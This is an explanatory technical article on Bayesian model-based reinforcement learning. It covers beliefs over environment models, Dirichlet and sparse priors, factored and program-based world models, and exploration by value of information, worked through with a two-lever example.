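# Bayesian reinforcement learning over environment models, and exploration by value of information

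## Unknown environments and the worth of finding out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from reward. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The agent has to find a way of acting that collects a lot of reward over time, usually without knowing at first how the environment responds to its actions. Bayesian reinforcement learning represents this uncertainty with probabilities. In the model-based variety, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, updates the distribution after each observation, and uses it to choose its next action.

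A distribution over environment models gives both a best guess and a measure of how far off that guess might be. This makes it possible to estimate how much reward the agent could expect to gain by learning more about its environment. Sometimes the gain is large, but often it is zero because the agent would act the same way whatever it learned.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state and of the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of an online shop. The state includes the customer's age and the contents of the shopping cart, and the action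 is the product that the shop suggests. The customer then buys it, keeps browsing or checks out, and the profit arrives at checkout. If the retailer knew how likely each response was, choosing suggestions would be purely a planning problem.

Later rewards count for less. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, ten units of reward one step away count as nine, and one unit per step forever, starting now, adds up to ten.

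The quantity that matters most for choosing is the Q-value, written $Q^*(s,a)$: the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. An action's Q-value is its mean immediate reward $\bar r(s,a)$ plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, and a state's value $V^*(s)$ is the Q-value of the best action there. Together these two statements make up the Bellman equation:

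$$Q^*(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Each half refers to the other, but a computer can still find the values by starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly until they settle. This procedure, called value iteration, works whenever the probabilities are known.

An agent can pull either of two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 5. The agent doesn't know the other lever's reward, which is always 10 in model A and always 1 in model B. A and B are candidate models, meaning fully specified environments that the agent considers possible. There is only one state, so pulling a lever affects only the agent's reward and what it knows.

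Suppose the agent pulls levers forever with $\gamma = 0.9$. In model A, the best policy earns 10 a step, for a discounted total of 100. The unknown lever has a Q-value of 100, and the safe lever has a Q-value of $5 + 0.9 \times 100 = 95$. In model B, the best policy earns 5 a step, for a discounted total of 50. The safe lever has a Q-value of 50, and the unknown lever has a Q-value of $1 + 0.9 \times 50 = 46$. The gaps are small because Q-values assume optimal play after the first pull, a strong assumption when the agent does not know which model it is in.

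### From prior to posterior

The agent's belief is its current probability distribution over candidate models. Say that it starts with probability 0.3 on model A and 0.7 on model B. This starting belief is the prior. To revise it the agent needs the likelihood, which is the probability that each model gives to what the agent has just observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales so that the results sum to one. For an observation $y$ and a model $M$, the revised belief, or posterior, is

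$$P(M \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M'} P(y \mid M')\,P(M')}.$$

The agent now runs a test that names the correct model 80% of the time, whichever model that is. If the result is "A", model A gets a weight of $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$ and model B gets $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$. Dividing model A's weight by the total, 0.38, gives it a probability of about 0.63. This is lower than the test's 80% accuracy because the agent initially gave model A a probability of only 0.3.

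In a full MDP, each observation is one step of experience, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $t$. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) defines the likelihood as the model's probability of that transition times its probability of that reward. In the lever example, one pull of the unknown lever is enough to identify the model. A payment of 10 has probability zero in model B, so the posterior on model A becomes one.

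Dearden and colleagues point out that virtually all model-based learners at the time kept a point estimate of the environment, a single best guess, and planned as if it were correct. A point estimate discards the uncertainty that can make exploration worthwhile. The unknown lever's mean payment is $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 1 = 3.7$. An agent with a 5 on offer has no reason to pull a lever that certainly pays 3.7, but it may have reason to try the unknown lever, which has the same mean and might pay 10.

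### Exploring and exploiting

An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best given what it knows, and explores when it takes a different action to learn more. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define exploration slightly more precisely as seeking information that could change which action appears best.

The two conflict because a learner has to gather its own data. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent that sees only a small part of its environment lacks the knowledge to make good decisions, while one that keeps investigating gives up reward it could have had. Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, warn that an agent may settle early on a poor policy "simply because it looks better than leaping into the unknown."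 With the levers, leaping into the unknown lowers expected immediate reward by $5 - 3.7 = 1.3$.

Simple methods explore by chance. Semi-uniform exploration takes the best-looking action with some fixed probability and a random one otherwise. Boltzmann exploration also randomizes, but favours actions with higher estimated Q-values. Neither method uses the agent's uncertainty. A semi-uniform learner would still occasionally pull the unknown lever after discovering that it always pays 1, even though it has nothing left to learn from it. To do better, the agent needs to measure the value of what it could learn from a pull, in the same units as the 1.3 that the pull costs.

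### Howard's value of information

The decision analyst Ronald Howard supplied that measure in 1966. Information is worth the improvement it brings to later decisions, so information that leaves every decision as it was is worth zero. For a single choice among actions with uncertain payoffs $U(a)$, the value of observing $y$ first is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

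The right side is the value the agent expects if it chooses now. The left side is the value it expects if it chooses after seeing $y$, averaged over the possible results.

Take one pull of one lever. Without information the agent pulls the safe lever and gets 5, since 5 beats 3.7. Perfect information would reveal the model before the pull. With probability 0.3 the agent learns that it is in model A and collects 10; with probability 0.7 it learns that it is in model B and collects 5 from the safe lever. Its expected payment is

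$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 5 = 6.5,$$

so perfect information is worth $6.5 - 5 = 1.5$. There is a shorter way to the same number. Only news of model A changes the choice, the change gains 5, and the news arrives with probability 0.3. News of model B is just as true and just as certain, but it contributes nothing.

Real tests are rarely perfect. With the 80% test from above, the calculation runs as follows.

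| Test result | Probability of result | Posterior on model A | Unknown lever's expected payment | Best choice | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.38 | 0.63 | 6.68 | Unknown lever | 6.68 |
| "B" | 0.62 | 0.10 | 1.87 | Safe lever | 5 |

The average over the two results is $0.38 \times 6.68 + 0.62 \times 5 = 5.64$, so the test is worth 0.64. This value again comes from the cases where the agent switches levers. With probability 0.24 the agent correctly switches to the better lever and gains 5, and with probability 0.14 it wrongly switches and gets 1 instead of 5, a loss of 4. The expected net gain is $1.20 - 0.56 = 0.64$.

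A weaker test can be worth nothing even though it provides evidence. At 60% accuracy, a result of "A" raises the probability of model A from 0.30 to about 0.39 and the unknown lever's expected payment to about 4.5, which is still less than the safe lever's 5. The agent pulls the safe lever whatever the result, so the test has no value. In this example, the same is true of any test with an accuracy between 50% and about 65%.

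Two general facts follow, and the University of Illinois engineering course *ECE 307* teaches both. First, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Second, perfect information sets an upper limit, so no test of which model is true can be worth more than 1.5 here. Both facts concern expected value before the result arrives and before subtracting the cost of the test. In the unlucky 14% of cases, the agent would have done better without the test.

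### Why reducing uncertainty is a different goal

Many exploration methods reward an agent for becoming less uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_M P(M)\log_2 P(M)$, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. Information gain, which goes back to Dennis Lindley in 1956, is the expected drop in entropy from an observation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats information gain as an appealing candidate for an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself in addition to the reward from the environment.

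The lever example shows how information gain differs from the value of information. The agent's prior has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, and perfect information removes all of it. If the safe lever's payment rises from 5 to 11, learning the model still removes 0.88 bits, but the unknown lever can no longer beat the safe one, so the value of that knowledge falls from 1.5 to zero. Similarly, the 60% test has a positive information gain (about 0.02 bits) but no value.

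*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that an agent that chooses observations by information gain alone can do arbitrarily badly. In the proof, a decision-maker must guess two hidden bits and may look at one of them first. One bit is a fair coin, and the other equals 1 with probability $q$, which is less than a half. A wrong guess about the biased bit matters much more than one about the fair bit. For example, suppose $q$ is 0.1 and a wrong guess carries a loss of 1 for the biased bit and 0.01 for the fair bit. Looking at the fair bit yields one bit of information and reduces the expected loss by 0.005, while looking at the biased bit yields only 0.47 bits but reduces the expected loss by 0.1. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore looks at the fair bit and gets a twentieth of the available value. That fraction approaches zero as the loss from a wrong guess about the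 fair bit shrinks.

The same problem arises in control engineering. *Active Noise Floor Estimation for Reliability-Optimal POMDPs* (2026), a paper on systems whose state the controller cannot fully observe, compares two rules for deciding when to measure physical noise. Under an entropy rule, the controller takes a measurement whenever uncertainty about the noise is large, whereas under the paper's own rule it does so only when the uncertainty could affect its guarantee of performance. Maximizing information gain is sensible if the purpose is an accurate map or model for its own sake, but it causes trouble when it ignores what depends on the information. This gap between information and usefulness is avoidable, since the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized entropy so that it can reflect any loss function, as *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) recounts.

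Sledge and Príncipe (2022) use "value of information" for a different criterion in *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning*. This criterion, from Ruslan Stratonovich and rate-distortion theory, gives the best benefit obtainable for a given rate of information between states and actions.

### Where the approach came from

The Bayesian treatment of unknown environments is older than most of reinforcement learning. In the early 1960s Richard Bellman and Alexander Feldbaum studied controllers that must learn about a system while running it. A technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), addressed MDPs, and Martin covered them at book length in *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which began as an MIT doctoral thesis. Strens (2000) cites Martin for the result that optimal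 choice over an infinite horizon requires an intractable integral over courses of action. Planning over beliefs is easy to define but, outside special cases, very hard to carry out. In 1998 Dearden, Friedman and Russell used Howard's value of information as a practical approximation, with probability distributions over Q-values and no model of the environment. A year later Dearden and colleagues derived those distributions from a belief over MDPs and used them to add a value of information to each action's mean Q-value. In 2003 Chalkiadakis and Boutilier extended the belief to cover the strategies of other agents.

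## Keeping and updating a belief over environment models

One pull of the unknown lever was enough to identify the true model, because no payment was possible under both models. In most environments, the same action can lead to different states, and each of those states is possible under several candidate models, so the agent's belief shifts only a little with each step.

### A finite list of candidates

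A robot tries to roll forward and may end up ahead, to the left or to the right. The agent has three candidate models of this action and initially gives each a probability of one third.

| Candidate model | Ahead | Left | Right | Belief after one move ahead | Belief after six moves ahead and two left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
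| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The agent applies Bayes' rule after every move. If the first move takes the robot ahead, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.27, 0.20 and 0.13. Dividing them by their total, 0.6, gives the beliefs in the fifth column, which become the prior for the next move. The agent needs to remember only how often each outcome occurred, because the order of the factors doesn't change a product. After eight moves, for example, model A's weight is proportional to $0.8^6 \times 0.1^2$ regardless of the order of the outcomes.

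Any factor that all the candidates share cancels in the division. If the three models agree about rewards, for instance, the rewards don't help tell them apart. A model that gave zero probability to something that then happened gets a weight of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. The weights sum to one even when every model on the list is wrong, a danger discussed in a later section.

A finite list of models limits what the agent can conclude. However long the robot practises, the agent will never settle on a 70% chance of moving ahead, because no candidate has that value. To allow every possible value, the agent needs infinitely many models.

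### Splitting the problem into rows

Dearden and colleagues fix the states, actions and possible rewards in advance and treat all the probabilities as unknown. Each way of filling in the table of probabilities is a candidate model, and the belief is a density over these tables. Bayes' rule still applies, but a computer can't apply it to one table at a time because there are infinitely many. The tables are also large. One of Dearden and colleagues' test problems, a maze with 56 states and four actions, has 224 state-action pairs. Each pair has its own distribution over 56 possible successor states, so the transitions alone have 12,320 free parameters.

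An assumption called parameter independence makes this manageable. Write $\theta^T_{s,a}$ for the successor probabilities of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta^R_{s,a}$ for its reward probabilities. The prior satisfies parameter independence if it is a product with one factor for each of these rows:

$$P(\theta) = \prod_s \prod_a P(\theta^T_{s,a})\, P(\theta^R_{s,a}).$$

In other words, if the agent learned the true probabilities in one row, it would learn nothing about any other row. Dearden and colleagues show that the posterior keeps this form after any amount of experience. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $t$, the likelihood is the probability of $t$ in one row times the probability of $r$ in another. Multiplying the current belief by this likelihood changes only two of its factors, so the result is still a product. This requires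 the agent to observe both the state it left and the state it reached. In the maze, one huge problem becomes 448 small ones, and each step affects two of them.

### Counting with a Dirichlet prior

Each small problem is to estimate an unknown probability vector from repeated draws. The standard prior for this is the Dirichlet distribution. For $L$ possible outcomes it has positive parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_L$ and the density

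$$P(\theta) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{L} \theta_i^{\alpha_i - 1}.$$

If outcome $i$ has occurred $N_i$ times, the likelihood is $\prod_i \theta_i^{N_i}$. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, which gives another Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_i + N_i$. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior stays in the same family, and Heckerman's *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020), a reissue of a 1998 text, presents the Dirichlet as the simple conjugate prior for draws of this kind. The probability of outcome $i$ on the next draw is its share of the total:

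$$P(\text{next outcome is } i) = \frac{\alpha_i + N_i}{\sum_j (\alpha_j + N_j)}.$$

Friedman and Singer (1999), in *Efficient Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Large Discrete Domains*, interpret the parameters as counts of imaginary examples seen before any real ones. The ratios between the counts represent the agent's initial guess, and their total represents its confidence in that guess.

Suppose the robot's agent starts with one imaginary example of each outcome and then makes the same eight moves as before.

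| Successor | Prior count | Observed | Posterior count | Mean probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

If $n_i$ is the posterior count for outcome $i$ and $n$ is the total of all the counts, the variance of that outcome's probability is $n_i(n - n_i)/(n^2(n+1))$. For the first row this is $7 \times 4/(121 \times 12) = 0.019$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14. After 80 moves in the same proportions, the mean would be 0.73 and the standard deviation only 0.05. A more confident prior slows learning. If the agent had started with ten imaginary examples of each outcome, the same eight moves would have raised its mean for "ahead" only from 0.33 to 0.42.

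A learner with a point estimate would use the observed frequencies, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and would treat a slip to the right as impossible after eight tries. It needs the same counts to compute those frequencies, so, as Dearden and colleagues say, keeping the full posterior takes essentially no more work than keeping a point estimate. The point estimate is often close to the posterior mean anyway, but the posterior also gives the agent standard deviations. The extra work is small only for the belief about the model. A Q-value depends on many rows at once, so to find its spread the agent has to draw whole models from the belief and solve them.

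### Large state spaces and sparse priors

The Dirichlet prior works poorly when there are many states and an action can reach only a few of them. For example, an agent in an environment with 1,000 states might start with a prior count of one for each successor, try an action ten times in one state, and always land in one of the same two states. Their combined posterior count is 12 out of 1,010, so the agent still assigns a 98.8% probability to landing somewhere new. It would need almost a thousand tries of that action in that state before it assigned half of the probability to the two familiar successors.

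Friedman and Singer solved this by making the set of possible outcomes itself uncertain. Their sparse-multinomial prior first gives a probability to each size $k$ that the set might have. All sets of the same size are equally likely, and within a set the probabilities follow an ordinary Dirichlet distribution with the same parameter $\alpha$ for each member. There are exponentially many sets, but any set that lacks an observed outcome has a posterior probability of zero, and the remaining sets of a given size are all equally likely. The sum over sets therefore reduces to a sum over sizes. If the agent has seen $k_o$ different outcomes in $N$ draws, its prediction for the next one is

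$$P(\text{next outcome is } i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\alpha + N_i}{k_o\alpha + N}\, C & \text{if } i \text{ has occurred before,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1 - C}{L - k_o} & \text{if it has not.} \end{cases}$$

The upper line is the ordinary Dirichlet prediction for an agent that has already seen everything possible, scaled down by a factor $C$. The remainder, $1 - C$, is the probability of something new. The factor is an average over the possible sizes,

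$$C = \sum_{k \ge k_o} \frac{k_o\alpha + N}{k\alpha + N}\, P(k \mid \text{data}),$$

and it approaches one as the data make larger sets improbable. In the example with 1,000 states, let $\alpha$ be 1 and let the prior probability of each size be half that of the size below it. After the ten transitions, the agent gives a probability of 75% to there being exactly two successors, and $C$ is about 0.976. The chance of a new state is then 2.4%. Because large sets contribute so little, the answer hardly depends on $L$, and the method also works when nobody knows how many states there are.

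The evidence for this prior comes from text prediction. Friedman and Singer predicted each character in a mixed collection of files from the character before it, with 256 possible characters, about 170 megabytes of training data and 35 megabytes of test data. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. The sparse prior reached 28.02, against 28.19 and 28.20 for two estimators from text compression. It did better on familiar characters but much worse on new ones, where its perplexity was above 3,800, compared with 803 and 142 for the others. That trade-off suits text compression, but a rare successor that has been assigned almost no probability may matter a great deal to an exploring agent. Friedman and Singer proposed MDPs as an application but did not test one.

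*Sparse Adaptive Dirichlet-Multinomial-like Processes* (Hutter, 2013) gives an alternative that takes less computation. It keeps the ordinary Dirichlet formula but sets the total of the prior counts to $m/(2\ln\frac{n+1}{m})$, where $n$ is the number of draws and $m$ the number of different outcomes so far. For ten draws and two outcomes, the total is about 0.6, compared with 1,000 above. The predictions are competitive with those from Bayesian averaging over all subsets of outcomes, which is slow. Strictly, the predictions no longer come from a single prior, since the prior counts change with the data.

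### What independence costs, and factored models

Parameter independence prevents the agent from generalizing. In Dearden and colleagues' maze, a move in a clear direction succeeds with probability 0.9 from every square, but an agent with independent rows has to learn this separately for each of the 224 state-action pairs. After a thousand moves in one half of the maze, it has learned nothing about the other half.

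The simplest remedy is to let similar states share parameters, so that experience in one updates the belief about all of them. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that learning then needs fewer samples, but that someone has to decide by hand which states should share them.

Factored models get a similar benefit from the way a state is described. Ross and Pineau (2012), in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*, describe each state by a list of features, and let the next value of each feature depend on only a few current features, its parents. Their test problem is a computer network in which each machine is either running or down, and a running machine is more likely to fail when its neighbours are down. Ten machines in a ring have 1,024 joint states, so a full table for one action has about a million free parameters. If each machine's next condition depends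 only on itself and its two neighbours, there are eight combinations of parent values per machine and 80 free parameters in total. The probability of a whole transition is the product over machines:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i=1}^{10} P(s'_i \mid \text{parents of machine } i \text{ in } s,\, a).$$

The belief is still a set of Dirichlet counts, now with one row for each machine and each combination of parent values. A single transition increases ten counts by one, and each of those counts applies in 128 of the joint states. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) extends this method to environments whose state the agent cannot see directly, by adding counts for the features it does observe. A weaker form of independence remains, because the agent still learns about two identical machines separately unless they share parameters.

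If nobody knows which features influence which, the graph of influences becomes part of the candidate model. With ten features there are $2^{100}$ possible graphs per action, too many to list, so Ross and Pineau keep a sample of graphs, each with a weight and its own full set of Dirichlet counts. The weights are updated by the rule for finite lists. Suppose two graphs have equal weight and differ only in whether machine 3 depends on machine 4, and machine 3 fails while machine 4 is down. The graph with the link has counts of 6 failures and 2 survivals for this situation, so it gave the failure a probability of 0.75. The graph without the link pools the cases where machine 4 is up or down. Its counts are 8 failures and 12 survivals, so it gave the failure a probability of 0.4. Multiplying each weight by its graph's probability and normalizing moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.65 and 0.35.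 Both graphs then add the failure to their counts.

If the sample contains no good graph, the observations stay improbable under every graph in it. Ross and Pineau track the overall likelihood of the observations, and when it falls below a threshold they draw new graphs from the posterior and recompute their counts from the whole history. Only the choice of graphs is approximate, since the counts within each graph are exact. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that, in experiments in some domains, learning the graph and the parameters together was more efficient than learning the parameters of a known graph. This may be because a graph with too few links pools more data into each count early on.

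### Ensembles of neural networks

Counting only works when situations recur, but a simulated walking robot, whose state consists of continuous joint angles and speeds, never visits exactly the same state twice. For such problems, researchers usually train neural networks to predict the next state. In principle the belief could be a distribution over a network's weights, but exact inference over them is intractable for deep networks. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random initializations. Where their predictions disagree, there is not yet enough data to determine the right prediction.

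Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, give the members of such an ensemble unequal weights. Their method, PhyB, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded data and cannot gather more. They train a large pool of networks on the data. The prior is a uniform draw from this pool, ten networks at a time in the main experiments. For each state and action, PhyB computes the value $q_i$ that the agent could expect afterwards if network $i$ were right, keeps the five networks with the lowest values, and weights them by

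$$w_i \propto e^{-q_i/\lambda}.$$

With the standard setting $\lambda = 0.33$, a network whose value is lower by 0.33 gets 2.7 times the weight.

This formula is used where the likelihood should be. Lin and colleagues argue that the scheme obeys Bayesian principles because the values $q_i$ depend on the data, but that condition is too weak. A likelihood measures how well a model predicted what happened, whereas here a network that fits the recorded transitions poorly can receive the largest weight if it predicts low reward. The weights also vary by state and action, and they would change if the rewards were altered but the transition data stayed the same. The data shape the belief earlier, when the networks are trained, so they are already part of what the paper calls the prior. The weighting deliberately makes the agent cautious, which is useful offline because an agent that trusts an overly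 optimistic prediction has no chance to discover the error.

On 18 simulated locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark, PhyB averaged 91.0, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. The next best method averaged 88.2. Replacing the weighted mixture with a single network from the pessimistic five lowered the score on all 12 datasets where Lin and colleagues tried it, in one case from 85.4 to 67.1. More pessimism was not always better. On three datasets that mix mediocre and expert behaviour, drawing five networks and keeping all of them scored higher than drawing ten and keeping the lowest five. These experiments show that averaging over several networks helps, but they do not test whether a network's weight reflects its chance of being right.

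### Candidate models written as programs

A candidate model can also be a short program that states the rules of the environment. Rules generalize well. For example, "yellow objects are deadly" covers every yellow object in every position. But the space of programs is enormous, and the posterior over it has no convenient formula.

In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) built an agent that learns video games in this way, from both play and written advice. Each candidate is a program, written in a simple game-description language, that specifies the types of objects, what happens when two objects collide, and how the player wins or loses. With five objects, there are already more than $10^{20}$ candidates. The prior favours simple games by giving any two types of object a 25% chance of interacting and each type a 10% chance of affecting whether the player wins or loses.

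The likelihood has two parts. For experience, the agent replays its own actions in each candidate game 20 times and counts how often the events that it observed occur. For advice, a language model receives a description of the candidate game, and the likelihood is the probability that it would then write exactly the message that the agent received. To update, the agent keeps 20 programs, resamples them in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and proposes changes to one rule at a time. It accepts a change with probability

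$$\min\left(1, \frac{P(\text{new program} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{old program} \mid \text{evidence})}\right).$$

These weights approximate a posterior because they come from a stated prior and a likelihood that measures fit to the evidence. The approximation is rough, since 20 programs are very few for such a space and 20 replays cannot measure small probabilities. The agent also uses the advice and its observations to choose proposals, and the acceptance rule does not correct for this bias, so the surviving programs lean towards whatever the proposals favoured. Ross and Pineau's rule for sampling graphs includes that correction.

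Colas and colleagues compared the agent with 120 people on ten games. From experience alone, the agent solved all ten within ten lives, and the median participant solved nine. A standard deep reinforcement learner solved no level of any game in that time. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent and from 4 to 2.25 for people. In one game, an agent and a person who had each read a false warning that green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. An agent that avoids the blocks never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

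*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) combines a program with Dirichlet counts, using each for a different purpose. It is designed for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which the agent sees only the screen and has to work out the rules and the goal. A language model writes a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. The program must reproduce every transition recorded so far. When a prediction fails, the language model rewrites the program until it fits again.

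In a deterministic game this test is a likelihood, since a deterministic program gives each observation a probability of one or zero. The prior is implicit in which programs the language model tends to write. A full Bayesian update would keep every program that passes, weighted by its prior, but OPINE-World keeps only one. The language model writes down rival explanations in English but gives them no weights that an update could revise, so OPINE-World has no posterior over programs.

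For each combination of object type, action and surroundings, the system keeps Dirichlet counts of the effects that followed, starting from one imaginary example of each effect. In the paper's example, moving right changed the player's position six times and did nothing four times, which gives smoothed probabilities of 7/12 and 5/12 and an entropy of 0.98 bits. Since the game is deterministic, this mixture suggests that the description is missing a feature, in this case whether there is a wall to the right. Splitting the ten cases by that feature lowers the average entropy to 0.59 bits, and the remaining entropy is due to the small number of examples. The counts give a true Dirichlet posterior, but it describes how often effects occur within a category that the system invented. Courtis and colleagues use it to find poorly understood interactions for the agent to try next, and use the program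 for prediction.

On the 25 public games, OPINE-World scored 84.3% with GPT-5.5 and 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, on a measure of how efficiently the agent uses its actions compared with people. The same language models scored 0.5% and 1.5% on their own. Removing the counts lowered the score with Claude Opus 4.8 to 58.2% and the number of completed games from 20 to 12. In nine games where the two versions progressed differently, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the version without counts observed 449, though both wrote programs that accounted for over 96% of the effects they had seen. The counts helped mainly by leading the agent to evidence it would otherwise have missed. They help less with objects the agent has never encountered. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a program that fits every past transition is not guaranteed to predict how such objects behave.

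## The value of learning an action's true worth

A belief over candidate models gives every action several possible Q-values, each with a probability. The unknown lever's Q-value, for example, is 100 with probability 0.3 and 46 with probability 0.7. Dearden and colleagues use this spread to decide which actions are worth trying. For each action, they calculate how much learning its exact Q-value would improve the agent's choice on average, and add the result to the action's mean Q-value.

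### Discoveries that change the choice

Let $q_a$ be the uncertain Q-value of action $a$ in the current state, with mean $\mathbb{E}[q_a]$ under the agent's belief. The favourite, $a_1$, is the action with the highest mean, and the runner-up, $a_2$, is the action with the second-highest. Without more information, the agent takes the favourite.

Now suppose it learns that the true Q-value of one action is $x$. If that action is a rival and $x$ is higher than the favourite's mean, the agent switches to the rival and gains the difference. If the action is the favourite itself and $x$ is lower than the runner-up's mean, the agent switches to the runner-up and again gains the difference. In every other case it does what it would have done anyway, so the knowledge is worth nothing:

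$$\text{Gain}_a(x) = \begin{cases} x - \mathbb{E}[q_{a_1}] & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } x > \mathbb{E}[q_{a_1}], \\ \mathbb{E}[q_{a_2}] - x & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } x < \mathbb{E}[q_{a_2}], \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent doesn't know $x$ in advance, so it averages the gain over its belief. The result is the action's value of perfect information (VPI):

$$\text{VPI}(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \text{Gain}_a(x)\, p(q_a = x)\, dx.$$

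With a finite list of models, the integral is a sum. Trying $a$ also has an expected cost, which is the amount by which its mean falls short of the favourite's. Subtracting this cost from the VPI gives $\text{VPI}(a) - (\mathbb{E}[q_{a_1}] - \mathbb{E}[q_a])$. The favourite's mean is the same whichever action the agent is considering, so it can drop that term and choose the action with the highest

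$$\mathbb{E}[q_a] + \text{VPI}(a).$$

To see how the spread matters, take a favourite that the agent knows to be worth exactly 10 and a rival with a mean of 9. If the belief about the rival is a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral works out as

$$\text{VPI} = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right) - 1 \times P(q > 10),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and the 1 is the gap between the two means. A standard deviation of 1 gives a VPI of 0.08 and a score of 9.08, so the agent stays with the favourite. A standard deviation of 4 gives a VPI of 1.15 and a score of 10.15, so it tries the rival. As the agent gathers data and its beliefs narrow, every VPI shrinks towards zero and the rule turns into simply taking the action with the highest mean.

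### The levers under VPI

At a discount factor of 0.9, the two levers come out as follows.

| Lever | Q-value in model A (probability 0.3) | Q-value in model B (probability 0.7) | Mean Q-value | VPI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 100 | 46 | 62.2 | 10.95 | 73.15 |
| Safe | 95 | 50 | 63.5 | 8.54 | 72.04 |

The safe lever has the higher mean Q-value because Q-values assume optimal play after the first pull, as if the agent would learn the model without exploring. An agent that chose by mean Q-value alone would pull the safe lever, learn nothing, and repeat the same choice forever.

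The unknown lever's VPI comes from model A, where the lever is worth 100, or 36.5 more than the favourite's mean. Its VPI is therefore $0.3 \times 36.5 = 10.95$. The safe lever's VPI comes from model B, where the lever is worth 50, or 12.2 less than the runner-up's mean. Its VPI is therefore $0.7 \times 12.2 = 8.54$. The unknown lever has the higher total of mean value and VPI, so the agent explores.

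Pulling the safe lever teaches the agent nothing, because it pays 5 in both models, yet the lever has a large VPI. VPI measures the value of being told the lever's Q-value, and being told that it is 50 would reveal that model B is true. The formula does not account for whether pulling the lever would reveal this.

The safe lever's VPI of 8.54 has a further problem. The gain function holds every other action at its mean, so when the safe lever is worth 50, the function counts a gain from switching to the unknown lever at 62.2. But the safe lever is worth 50 only in model B, where the unknown lever is worth 46, so switching would lose 4. The unknown lever's VPI is also too high, because the formula compares its value of 100 in model A with the safe lever's mean of 63.5 rather than with the 95 that the safe lever is worth in that model. Knowing the model before this pull would add only $0.3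 \times (100 - 95) = 1.5$. The formula would be right if the two Q-values were independent, but both depend on which model is true.

These errors do little harm here because they inflate both scores. With these payments, the agent explores whenever it gives model A a probability above about 0.072. Under exact planning, covered in a later section, the threshold is about 0.074.

### Bayesian Q-learning

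The rule first appeared in 1998 in *Bayesian Q-learning*, where the agent has no model of its environment. Ordinary Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores one number for each state and action. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $t$, it moves the stored number part of the way towards a new estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(t,a')\right),$$

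where the learning rate $\eta$ is the size of the move. Dearden and colleagues replaced each number with a probability distribution.

Dearden and colleagues start from the return, the total discounted reward the agent receives when it takes an action and then acts optimally. The return varies from one attempt to the next, and its mean is the Q-value. They assume that returns are normally distributed because each is a sum of many random rewards. This is fairly reasonable when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1, but much less so when one or two rewards make up most of the total.

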